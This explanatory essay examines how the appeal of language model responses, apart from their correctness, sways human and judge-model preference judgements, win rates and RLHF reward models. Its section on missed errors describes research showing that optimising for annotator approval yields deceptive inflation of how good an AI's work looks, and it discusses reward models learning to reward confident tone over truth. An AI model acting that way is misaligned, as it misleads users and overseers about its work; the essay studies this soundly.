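# How the desirability of a response, apart from its correctness, shapes human judgements of language model output

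## Preference judgements, win rates and the meaning of desirability

Many prompts given to large language models, such as requests for a letter of condolence or a summary of a meeting, have no single right response. A program can't mark these responses the way it marks a multiple-choice test because, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), it is hard to collect enough sample answers to cover everything that would be acceptable. Researchers and developers therefore often rely on preference judgements, in which they put two responses side by side and ask which is better.

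Someone asked which response is better may reward accuracy, but also a confident tone, agreement with their own opinion, extra detail or a neat layout. The recorded choice looks the same either way. Researchers have tried to separate these influences, mostly by changing one feature of a response and measuring how choices shift, or by analysing large collections of votes. The distinction matters in practice because these choices are used both to rank chatbots and to train them.

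### One comparison

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then chooses one of the responses. The annotator may be a person, such as a paid crowd-worker or an ordinary user, or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to pick the better response. Judge models are cheap and fast. Whether tone or confidence sways them as it sways people has to be tested, and a result about one kind of annotator may not hold for the other.

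Raters record their preferences on different scales. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie. Developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before they train on it. Lambert says they rely on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a win only means that a response was judged better than its rival, so one response can win even when both are wrong.

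A preference judgement also doesn't show why the annotator chose one response over the other. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that annotators look for shortcuts, so they rely more on surface features such as fluency than on facts, which take effort to check. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a paper on judge models, divides the judgement into perception and prioritization. Perception is how the annotator compares the responses on each attribute, such as specificity or factual correctness. Prioritization is how much weight the annotator gives each difference in the overall verdict. Two annotators can thus disagree because one missed an error, or because both saw it but only one counted it against the response.

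### The win rate

Researchers summarise many comparisons in a win rate, the share in which the annotator prefers one system's response to another's. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, write it as

$$\text{WinRate}(m,b)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_e(z_m\mid x)>Q_e(z_b\mid x)\}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z_m$ is the response of the tested model $m$, and $z_b$ is the reference response from a baseline model $b$. $Q_e$ is the quality of a response according to annotator $e$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the tested response has the higher quality and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts.

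If an annotator judges responses to ten prompts, preferring the tested model's response on six and the reference response on three and calling one a tie, the formula gives the tested model a win rate of 6/10, or 60%. The reference wins 30%, so the two figures do not add up to 100%. A common remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives 6.5/10, or 65%, against 35%. A model compared with its own identical responses then scores 50%, as it should, rather than the zero it would get under the strict formula.

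With only ten comparisons, the standard error of that 65% is about 15 percentage points, so the tested model might well be no better than the baseline. Even a precise win rate would only show how often the annotator prefers the model's responses to the reference responses. A model could win 65% of its comparisons with ten false answers if the annotator liked enough of the reference responses less.

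### AlpacaEval and Arena

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. In the version that Dubois and colleagues study, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, supplies one fixed reference response to each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge model. It receives the tested response and the reference response in random order and outputs a probability that the tested one is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, a run costs less than ten dollars and takes under three minutes. The benchmark now reports a length-controlled win rate by default, which uses regression to correct for differences in length.

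The choice of reference makes a great difference. The entry that AlpacaEval lists as "gpt4" won 95.3% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Once GPT-4 Turbo had become the reference, the same entry won 23.6%. (The judge model changed at the same time, so the reference may not account for the whole drop.)

AlpacaEval's developers checked their judge models against human choices. This is a limited safeguard because the human choices were inconsistent, with a single crowd-worker agreeing with the majority of three others only 65.7% of the time. The developers also warn in their documentation that judge models may favour style over factuality, as crowd-workers often do.

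Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website with human annotators. A user types a prompt and sees responses from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. The user can pick either response, call a tie or reject both as bad. In *How It Works*, Arena tells users to decide which answer best fits their needs, which is a broader question than which one is true. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyses 128,317 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Users picked one response in about 69% of them, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both in 15%, an outcome that a win rate does not record.

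Arena has no fixed reference response, so it converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model for paired comparisons. Each chatbot $i$ gets a rating $r_i$, and the probability that it beats chatbot $j$ is $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A chatbot has a 50% chance of beating one with an equal rating and about a 73% chance of beating one rated one unit lower.

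### From choices to a chatbot

Developers use the same equation to train language models on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a number to any response. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

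For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $R$ learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response already scores one unit higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one unit lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the other response's. The loss has no term for truth, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that annotators chose correct responses, and anything else they consistently chose affects the scores in the same way. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score per response also cannot represent circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

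RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and human preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Desirability, correctness and appeal

Hu and colleagues treat the quality an annotator sees in a response as a function of its information mass and its desirability. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy and which rises with length. Desirability is the probability that the annotator will accept the response, regardless of its length. They separate the two because some faults, such as toxicity, don't depend on length.

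Hu and colleagues treat correctness as part of desirability, alongside toxicity and consistency, and describe desirability as the trustworthiness of a response. That description does not quite fit their definition, because an annotator who misses an error may readily accept a smoothly written false answer. An untrustworthy response can therefore have a high probability of acceptance. Acceptance, unlike truth, also depends on who is judging.

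Desirability is therefore too broad a term for the qualities other than truth that influence annotators. Hu and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to reason badly in one condition and to be abusive in another. Both count as lowering desirability, though abuse need not make an answer less true. A narrower term is appeal, the part of desirability that remains when correctness is held fixed. It includes tone, confidence and agreement with the user. Correctness means that a response's claims are true and its reasoning is sound, which someone has to establish independently of whether the annotator likes the response.

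An invented example makes the difference concrete. A user asks why Norway is colder in January than in July. The reason is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Distance from the Sun cannot explain it, since the Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January. Each of these four answers has twenty words:

| | Attractive | Unattractive |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Good question, and the answer is simple: in January the northern half of the Earth tilts away from the Sun. | You should have learned this at school: in January the northern half of the Earth tilts away from the Sun. |
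| **Wrong** | Good question, and the answer is simple: in January the Earth as a whole is farthest away from the Sun. | You should have learned this at school: in January the Earth as a whole is farthest away from the Sun. |

A researcher isolates appeal by comparing the two correct answers. Both give the same explanation, so a consistent preference for the polite one must come from its manner. Comparing the two wrong answers also isolates appeal, and is worth doing because politeness might matter more or less when the content is bad.

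The researcher can isolate correctness by comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one when both are polite or both are rude. Annotators who split evenly on such a pair either do not know the astronomy or do not care whether the answer gets it right.

When annotators choose between a rude correct answer and a polite wrong one, correctness favours the first and politeness the second. If 40 of 100 annotators pick the wrong answer, many of them may believe its false explanation, which is a common misconception, so the result doesn't show that all 40 value politeness above truth. If 35 of 100 pick the wrong answer even when both are polite, the insult accounts for only about five of the 40. Asking annotators separately which answer is true would also help to distinguish those who missed the error from those who saw it but disliked the insult more. Comparing a polite correct answer with a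 rude wrong one is of little use for this purpose, because annotators could prefer the first for either its correctness or its politeness.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test along these lines for reward models. For each prompt, they prepared a correct and a wrong answer, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. They then paired every correct version with every wrong one. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) observes, a reward model that scores only substance should do well on all nine pairings. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer wrong answer. On the pairings where style favoured the wrong answer, even a leading reward model of 2024 chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than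 guessing.

That result shows style overriding correctness in reward models, but it does not establish how people would choose. The design also never compares two correct answers, so it cannot isolate the effect of appeal. Its styles differ in more than appearance. In the chat portion, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed plain ones average 351, so a preference for the detailed version may be a preference for information.

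### When appeal is part of quality

An annotator who prefers the polite correct answer about Norway is not making a mistake. Clear writing helps a reader understand, and courtesy makes it easier to ask the next question. Lambert objects to the phrase "just style" on these grounds, arguing that style is closely tied to the information itself and that making a model more fun to use has value. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a longer answer can serve readers well if it is thorough rather than padded. There is also no single correct taste. Fradkin and colleagues treat accuracy and style as separate attributes and let users differ in how much they value each. Their example is someone who usually likes detailed explanations but today asks for a short one.

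Confidence and agreement are harder cases than courtesy, because a reader can take them as evidence that an answer is correct. A firm tone suggests that the answer is well founded, and sometimes it is. Choosing the firmer of two correct answers does the reader no harm. But a reward model trained on thousands of such choices may learn to reward firmness itself, and it would then give wrong answers the same credit for being firm.

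## Formal models of what annotators reward

Researchers need a model of how correctness, tone, length and layout combine before they can work out how much each contributed to a win rate. Hu and colleagues divide quality into desirability and information mass. Economists instead give each response a utility, the sum of separate contributions from its accuracy, style and length. Neither approach explains why a pleasing style helps a response win, so researchers draw on older work in psychology to explain it.

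### Desirability plus information mass

For an annotator $e$, a prompt $x$ and a response $z$, write $Q_e$ for quality, $D_e$ for desirability and $H_e$ for information mass. In a preprint of their paper, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, propose that

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

The constant of proportionality does not affect a win rate, because the tested response wins whenever its $D + H$ exceeds that of the reference response.

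Taken literally, this is a strong claim, because it fixes how much desirability makes up for a lack of information. $D$ is the probability of acceptance, and $H$ is an entropy. For GPT-4's responses to AlpacaEval prompts, $H$ averages 0.48 when the responses are concise (about 112 words) and 0.61 when they are detailed (about 488 words). A rise of 0.13 in $D$ should therefore make up for the difference in entropy. This figure is also arbitrary, because it depends on the base of the logarithm used to compute $H$. With base-2 instead of natural logarithms, the entropies would be 1.44 times as large and the necessary rise would be 0.19.

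The version that Hu and colleagues published in 2025 drops the sum and treats quality only as some function of the two components:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\leftarrow\{D_e(z\mid x),\,H_e(z\mid x)\}$$

This removes the arbitrary exchange rate but predicts much less. The formula leaves open whether more information always helps and whether any amount of it could make up for an insult. It implies only that two responses with equal desirability and information mass have equal quality, however else they differ.

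### How to calculate information mass

Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional matrix entropy, following work by Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*. The calculation starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. It takes $N$ prompts with their responses and goes as follows:

1. Join the embedding of each prompt to the embedding of its response, which gives one longer vector $u_i$ per pair.
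2. Subtract the average of all these vectors from each one and scale the result to length 1. Call it $\bar u_i$.
3. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar u_i\bar u_i^{\top}$, which describes how the entries vary together.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the variation that lies along one independent direction. The joint entropy is $H(X,Z)=-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j$.
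5. Take the block of the matrix that concerns the prompts alone, rescale it so that its eigenvalues also add up to 1, and compute its entropy $H(X)$ in the same way.
6. Subtract the second entropy from the first: $H(Z\mid X)=H(X,Z)-H(X)$.

Entropy is zero when all the variation lies along one direction and $\log k$ when it spreads evenly over $k$ directions. Suppose the prompts vary evenly along two directions, and the responses vary evenly along two directions unrelated to the prompts. The joint matrix then has four eigenvalues of 1/4 and an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Subtracting the entropy of the prompts alone, $\log 2$, leaves a conditional entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the embedding of each response copied that of its prompt, the conditional entropy would be zero.

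It would also be zero if a chatbot answered every prompt with the same thousand-word essay, because step 2 would subtract the essay. The six steps thus measure how much a set of responses varies beyond the variation in the prompts, not how much information one response contains.

The calculation does not work for a single prompt and response, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros. Yet Hu and colleagues plot information mass against word count for GPT-4's responses and report an average value per answer. Wei and colleagues can get a value for one sentence because they use a separate vector for each token. Hu and colleagues may have done something similar, but their formula pairs each prompt vector with a response vector. With token vectors, the prompt and response would need the same number of tokens, which they rarely have.

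Another of their appendices describes a different quantity, the average token-level conditional entropy. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token $v$ that could come next. The entropy of those probabilities is high when many continuations are plausible. For a response of $T$ tokens the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,z_{<t})\log p(v\mid x,z_{<t})\Big)$$

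where $z_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. This works for a single answer, but an average need not rise with length. A long, predictable answer can score lower than a short, surprising one. The two appendices therefore describe measures that could rank the same answers differently, and it is unclear which of them produced the published values.

Researchers also interpret matrix entropy in different ways. *EntropyPrune* (2026), a method for reducing the computation that image-reading models need, uses it to measure information content. Wei and colleagues interpret it as randomness. They compare how an untrained and a trained model represent the same sentence, and treat a fall in entropy as a sign that training has removed noise. The two interpretations are compatible, since a more varied set of vectors takes more information to describe. But neither concerns truth, and an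 invented date can add as much entropy as a real one. Hu and colleagues define information mass "as evaluated by an annotator", but none of the six steps involves the annotator, so an answer would get the same value whether the annotator was an astronomer or a child.

### The trouble with desirability

A more basic problem is that desirability is a probability of acceptance, and acceptance is already a judgement very close to the preference that the model should explain. The two can differ, since an annotator may find both answers acceptable and still prefer one. But if annotators prefer another answer to an abusive one, saying that they were less likely to accept the abusive answer explains little.

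Measuring desirability separately would make the model testable. Researchers could show one group of annotators single responses and ask only whether each is acceptable. They could then check whether those acceptance rates, together with information mass, predict how other annotators choose between pairs. Hu and colleagues don't measure desirability in this way. They match GPT-4's abusive and badly reasoned responses to its ordinary ones in entropy, and attribute the lower win rates to lower desirability. Their results show that the judge model penalises both kinds of response, but not that a single underlying quantity explains both penalties.

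Unless $D$ is measured independently, the model can fit almost any result. If annotators preferred bullet points to plain paragraphs of equal entropy, the bullet points would count as more desirable. The model also cannot separate correctness from appeal, because $D$ includes both.

The definition also makes desirability independent of length. An insult is undesirable at any length, but a one-line reply to a request for a detailed travel plan may be unacceptable because it is short. Hu and colleagues' results also count against the definition. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts at several lengths and compared the answers with its ordinary ones. Answers of 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of the time, but answers of 800 to 1,000 words won 67.0%, even though their average entropy was higher. Hu and colleagues suggest that excessive length reduced desirability, for instance by making the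 answers less consistent. If so, desirability depends on length, at least in practice.

Hu and colleagues also have some evidence against this explanation. Five trained people rated 50 answers from each length band for confusion, redundancy and dilution of meaning, on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Between the two longest bands, confusion rose from 1.24 to 1.29, redundancy from 1.51 to 1.57 and dilution from 1.49 to 1.53. The researchers consider the changes across all the bands too small to suggest a significant loss of quality. But the win rates came from GPT-4's judgements, and it may have penalised something that the human raters hardly noticed.

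### Adding up utilities

Economists who study choice use random-utility models. Each response has a utility $U=V+\varepsilon$ for the annotator. The systematic part $V$ depends on features that the researcher has measured, and the random part $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. A simple version is

$$V=aA+\sum_k b_k s_k+c\,\ell$$

where $A$ is accuracy, each $s_k$ is a feature of style, such as courtesy or the use of a table, and $\ell$ is length. The weights $a$, $b_k$ and $c$ describe how much each feature matters to the annotator.

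The annotator picks response 1 over response 2 if $V_1+\varepsilon_1>V_2+\varepsilon_2$. Researchers usually assume that the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the type-I extreme value distribution. Their difference then follows a logistic distribution, so

$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\sigma(V_1-V_2)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that each response's score is now a sum of parts.

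An invented example shows how the parts trade off. Suppose correctness adds 1.2 to a response's utility, courtesy adds 0.5 and helpful detail adds 0.3:

| Comparison | Difference in utility | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong, in the same style | 1.2 | 77% |
| Courteous and detailed against curt and brief, both correct | 0.8 | 69% |
| Correct but curt and brief against wrong but courteous and detailed | 0.4 | 60% |
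| Correct, courteous and detailed against wrong, curt and brief | 2.0 | 88% |

Here the wrong answer wins 40% of the time when it has the better style. It would win half the time if its style advantage were worth 1.2. Researchers estimate how much style offsets an error from annotators' choices, so the estimate does not depend on the base of a logarithm. Percentage points can mislead because, as the table shows, the same style advantage adds 19 points when both answers are correct but only 11 when the better-styled answer would win 77% of the time without it.

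Fradkin and colleagues apply a fuller version of this model to votes on Arena. They measure thirteen features of each response, including length, lists, emoji, tone and hedging. A judge model scores each response's accuracy from 0 to 10 without reference to the vote. In their model of the votes, a lower accuracy score can never raise utility, but the loss from each one-point drop can vary, so a fall from 4 to 3 can matter more than a fall from 10 to 9.

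They also treat rejecting both responses as a third option with a utility $V_0$ of its own. For a given user, the probability of rejecting both is

$$\frac{e^{V_0}}{e^{V_0}+e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}$$

This model also includes acceptability, which Hu and colleagues count as part of desirability, and uses separate votes to measure it. Because a judge model scores accuracy separately, researchers can estimate how much style matters at a given level of accuracy. But if the judge model misses a false claim, the response counts as accurate, and some of the effect of correctness may end up in the weights for style.

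Random-utility models also assume that annotators have preferences to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on the context, and some come from people who had no preference until someone asked. Researchers can fit a utility model to all three kinds of annotation, but the fitted weights won't show which kind they came from.

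### Taste and inference

A positive weight on a confident tone could reflect direct taste, if the annotator simply likes confidence, or inference, if the annotator can't check the facts cheaply and goes by the tone instead. Both can be written as

$$V=b\,s+w\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{cues})$$

where $s$ is 1 for a firm answer and 0 for a hesitant one. The weight $b$ represents taste, and $w$ is how much the annotator cares about correctness. The last term is how likely the answer seems to be correct, given the cues the annotator has noticed.

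Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct ones sound firm, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a firm answer is correct with probability 0.6 and a hesitant one with probability 0.4. An annotator with no taste for firmness ($b=0$) and $w=2$ gives the firm answer an extra 0.4 in utility, so picks it about 60% of the time. Favouring firm answers is sensible for someone who can't look up the correct one. But if training then makes all the chatbot's answers sound firm, a firm answer is correct only half the time, and annotators who still judge by tone will overestimate how likely it is to be correct.

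Researchers could separate the two routes by convincing annotators that both answers are correct. Any remaining preference would then reflect their taste.

The inference route is an instance of the lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to human judgement in 1955. In this model, a judge can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly and infers it from cues such as length. A cue may be a good or a poor guide to the quality, and the judge may rely on it more or less than its accuracy justifies. Researchers estimate that reliance by collecting many judgements of objects with different cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the lens model to study how people rate chatbots.

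People may not know which cues they used. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from 1,396 people and found that the reasons participants gave for their choices matched the qualities they perceived more closely than they matched the measured features of the text. Someone could thus honestly report choosing the more factual answer when its length made it seem factual.

People can also draw inferences from cues by way of a general impression. In the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, an overall opinion of a person influences judgements of that person's individual traits. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes a weak form, in which people guess that traits they know little about are good because they like the person's other traits, from a strong form, in which liking the person changes their judgement of traits they can see clearly.

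To test the strong form, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a video interview with a Belgian college instructor. Half saw him act warm and respectful towards students, and half saw him act cold and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent followed a similar pattern. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both versions, so he had not simply looked nicer when acting warm. The silent videos could not rule out a change in his accent. Most of the students asked denied that their liking for him had affected their ratings.

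Appearance and accent are matters of taste, so this experiment does not show that warmth makes a false claim more believable. A 1974 study by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, is closer to what annotators do, because the participants had the whole text they were judging in front of them. Male students rated an essay more highly when they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

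Research on processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in, provides more direct evidence about judgements of truth. (In writing about language models, "fluency" usually means smooth, grammatical prose, which may produce that feeling.) In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed on a white background in either clearly visible or paler colours. The students judged the pale statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often. The colour gave no information about geography, so appeal affected belief while the content was held fixed.

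The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. It also depends on what people have learned. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease of processing with falseness, and found that the usual link between ease and truth was easier to reverse when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. We would expect this if people treat ease as a cue and not just as a pleasure. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, add that the effect depends on whether the source of the ease matches the kind of judgement. A result about coloured type therefore may not apply to headings or well-organised paragraphs.

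All these experiments used people. A judge model might favour confident or tidy answers because it learned similar associations from human writing, but only experiments on judge models can show whether it does.

### When annotators miss an error

Taste and inference matter most when annotators fail to notice that an answer is wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a general version of this problem, in which annotators see only part of what an AI system did. RLHF then favours behaviour that looks good to the annotators. The paper proves that a system which maximises how good its behaviour looks to them will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means making its work look better than it is, and overjustification means sacrificing real performance to make a good impression. An annotator who can read a whole response but cannot check whether it is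 true is in a similar position.

A small invented model shows how much detection matters. An annotator compares an appealing wrong answer with a plain correct one. With probability $d$, the annotator notices the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the appealing answer wins with probability $p$, so its overall chance of winning is

$$(1-d)\,p$$

Let $p$ be 0.7. If annotators notice the error 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of comparisons. If they notice it only 20% of the time, it wins 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, even though their response to appeal has not changed. The wrong answer wins a majority of comparisons when annotators notice the error less than about 29% of the time.

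The win rate alone does not determine $d$ and $p$. A figure of 42% could also come from annotators who notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose the appealing answer 60% of the time. A second comparison, between an appealing and a plain answer that are both correct, would give an estimate of $p$. If the appealing answer won 70% of the time, a 42% win rate for the wrong answer would imply a $d$ of 1 − 0.42/0.7, or 0.4.

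The estimate assumes that an annotator who notices the error always rejects the answer. If such annotators still chose it 20% of the time because they liked its manner, its win rate at $d=0.4$ would be 50% instead of 42%. The estimate also assumes that appeal does not affect detection. A halo effect could easily violate this second assumption, since someone who already trusts a well-written answer has less reason to check it. If good writing lowered the detection rate from 40% to 20%, the wrong answer's win rate would rise from 42% to 56% even if $p$ stayed the same.

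## Degrading responses by instruction, with a model as judge

Hu and colleagues tested whether desirability affects win rates by having GPT-4 write deliberately bad answers and then compare them with its normal ones. On AlpacaEval, abusive answers won 4.2% of these comparisons and illogical ones 3.0%. A judge model can penalise serious faults heavily. But most of the faults damaged correctness as well as appeal, and no human annotator judged the bad answers.

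The same version of GPT-4, from November 2023, wrote the answers, supplied the reference responses and acted as judge. The other models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates are now mainly a historical record. The design is still worth studying because later tests share many of its strengths and problems.

### The eight conditions

In seven of the conditions, GPT-4 received an extra instruction about how to answer. In the eighth, the researchers simply repeated its normal answer.

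| Condition | What GPT-4 had to do |
|---|---|
| Logical | Move clearly from assumptions to conclusion and explain each step |
| Relevant | Address the question directly and show how each related point bears on it |
| Biased | Favour some ideas without justification and disregard contrary evidence |
| Inconsistent | Contradict earlier answers or established facts in a noticeable way |
| Illogical | Argue from superstition, irrelevant information and fallacies such as the straw man |
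| Verbose | Fill the answer with trivia, unrelated details and anecdotes |
| Toxic | Be aggressive and offensive, with harsh criticism and derogatory remarks |
| Pasted | Nothing new: the normal answer appears three times in a row |

An answer full of insults might lose merely because it has less room for information. Hu and colleagues therefore tried to give the answers in every condition the same information mass:

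1. They had GPT-4 answer the prompts several times under each instruction, using about as many words as in its normal answers.
2. They calculated the conditional entropy of the new answers.
3. They adjusted the constraints and generated the answers again until the entropy was within 0.005 of the normal answers' entropy.

The normal answers to AlpacaEval prompts average 373 words and have an entropy of 0.57. The researchers held the word count near that level, so a "verbose" answer in this experiment is one of ordinary length in which trivia replaces useful material. A low win rate for verbose answers is therefore not evidence that the judge penalizes length. Insults also replace useful material in the answers that contain them.

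The pasted answers are the exception, since three copies of a 373-word answer come to about 1,100 words. The researchers treat the information mass of these answers as unchanged because repetition adds no information.

The published average entropies miss the target slightly. On AlpacaEval, the inconsistent answers average 0.56 and the verbose ones 0.58, so they cannot both be within 0.005 of the same value. In a separate condition, more detailed answers raised entropy by 0.04 and the win rate by 16 points, so a mismatch of 0.01 might change the win rate by about four points. That hardly matters for the bad answers, which lost at least 37 points, but it could matter more for the logical and relevant instructions, which gained only seven and four.

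Answers with equal entropy also need not be equally useful, because the measure counts trivia too.

### Win rates with three judges

The table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4's normal answers, which score 50% by construction. The last two columns come from repeating the experiment with two versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as judge instead of GPT-4. One version has 70 billion parameters and the other has 8 billion.

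| Condition | GPT-4 judge, AlpacaEval | GPT-4 judge, five other datasets | Llama 3 70B judge, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B judge, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 57.1 | 53.9–56.4 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Relevant | 54.0 | 51.3–56.7 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Normal | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Pasted | 13.0 | 7.5–18.3 | 24.6 | 46.7 |
| Inconsistent | 10.6 | 7.5–13.5 | 14.3 | 30.8 |
| Verbose | 9.3 | 9.2–14.7 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
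| Biased | 7.8 | 7.3–15.6 | 14.3 | 27.3 |
| Toxic | 4.2 | 1.2–10.6 | 8.0 | 29.4 |
| Illogical | 3.0 | 2.3–6.1 | 4.3 | 20.1 |

With GPT-4 as judge, the gap between good and bad answers is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the faults is less certain, because the win rates for toxic and illogical answers differ by 1.2 points, not much more than the standard error of the difference. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain from the instruction to be logical is clear, but the gain from the instruction to be relevant is less certain.

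Three of the five other datasets overlap with AlpacaEval, which already contains the 252 prompts of the Self-Instruct test set, the 80 of the Vicuna set and 156 from the Koala set. LIMA and WizardLM, with 300 and 218 prompts, provide a more independent check. The degraded answers won between 1.7% and 18.3% of comparisons on those two, so the broad result holds.

Degraded answers also win less often than normal ones when other models write them and GPT-4 judges them against its own answers. On AlpacaEval, normal answers from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, won 54.5% of comparisons, and its degraded answers won between 4.0% and 13.1%. Llama 3 70B won 34.3% with normal answers and at most 5.7% with degraded ones. GPT-3.5 won 15.5% and at most 4.6%, respectively.

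But the fault that lowered the win rate most depended on the model that wrote the answers. For GPT-4o it was pasting, with a win rate of 4.0%. For Llama 3 70B it was inconsistency, at 0.4%, and for Qwen1.5 72B, a model from Alibaba, it was toxicity, at 1.1%. Either the judge penalised the same fault differently in different answers, or the models followed the instructions to different degrees. For example, one model's "toxic" answers may be more toxic than another's.

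### Which faults concern appeal?

Three of the instructions target correctness directly. An illogical answer has unsound reasoning, an inconsistent one contradicts known facts, and a biased one ignores evidence. A judge scoring only correctness would reject many of these answers, but a judge scoring only manner might reject them too, because fallacies and contradictions also make an answer unpleasant to read. Nobody marked the answers for accuracy, so the penalty can't be divided between correctness and manner.

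The toxic condition, like the rude but correct answer about Norway, comes closer to isolating appeal. But its instruction calls for inflammatory language throughout an answer of normal length, which may have displaced some of the explanation. Hu and colleagues did not report a manipulation check, such as counting how many facts remained or how often GPT-4 refused to be abusive.

Pasting is the best test of appeal in the experiment. The pasted answer repeats the normal one three times, so for most questions it is exactly as correct. An exception is a request for one headline, which three copies fail to satisfy. Pasted answers won only 13.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, which suggests that GPT-4 heavily penalised a fault of presentation when correctness was nearly fixed. The result also shows that GPT-4 did not reward length in itself.

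The two positive instructions raise a different problem. The paper prints one pair of answers, to a question about improving a score used in image analysis. The normal answer is a list of thirteen tips. The logical answer explains what the score measures, groups its advice by stage of work and ends with a conclusion. It may well be better reasoned, but its layout and content also differ, so a preference for it could reflect any of these changes.

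The faults are also much cruder than those in ordinary chatbot answers, where people rarely have to choose between a helpful answer and a deliberately offensive one. Testing such extreme cases can show that enough abuse outweighs whatever an answer gets right, but not how a slightly curt tone compares with a small factual error, which is closer to the choice annotators usually face. When nearly every degraded answer loses, there is little variation to use in estimating a trade-off.

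### How much depends on the judge

In the preprint of their paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 as both judge and baseline may build its preferences into the results. A simple preference for its own output cannot explain the main table, because GPT-4 wrote both answers in each comparison. But its normal answers are probably closer to what it would write when judging, which may have biased the judgements in their favour.

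The Llama 3 judges provide a partial check. The 70B version gave fairly similar results, with every degraded condition below 25%. The 8B version was much more lenient, choosing the toxic answer 29.4% of the time and the pasted answer 46.7%.

A weak judge makes more random choices, which pushes every win rate towards 50%. To see whether that explains the result for pasting, we can invert the logistic formula for choices and convert each win rate $p$ into a difference in utility, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Pasting lowered an answer's utility by 1.90 units with GPT-4 as judge and by 0.13 units, or 7% as much, with Llama 3 8B. For the other five faults, Llama 3 8B's penalties were between 28% and 40% of GPT-4's. Random choice alone would shrink all the penalties by a similar proportion, so Llama 3 8B seems to have penalised repetition unusually lightly.

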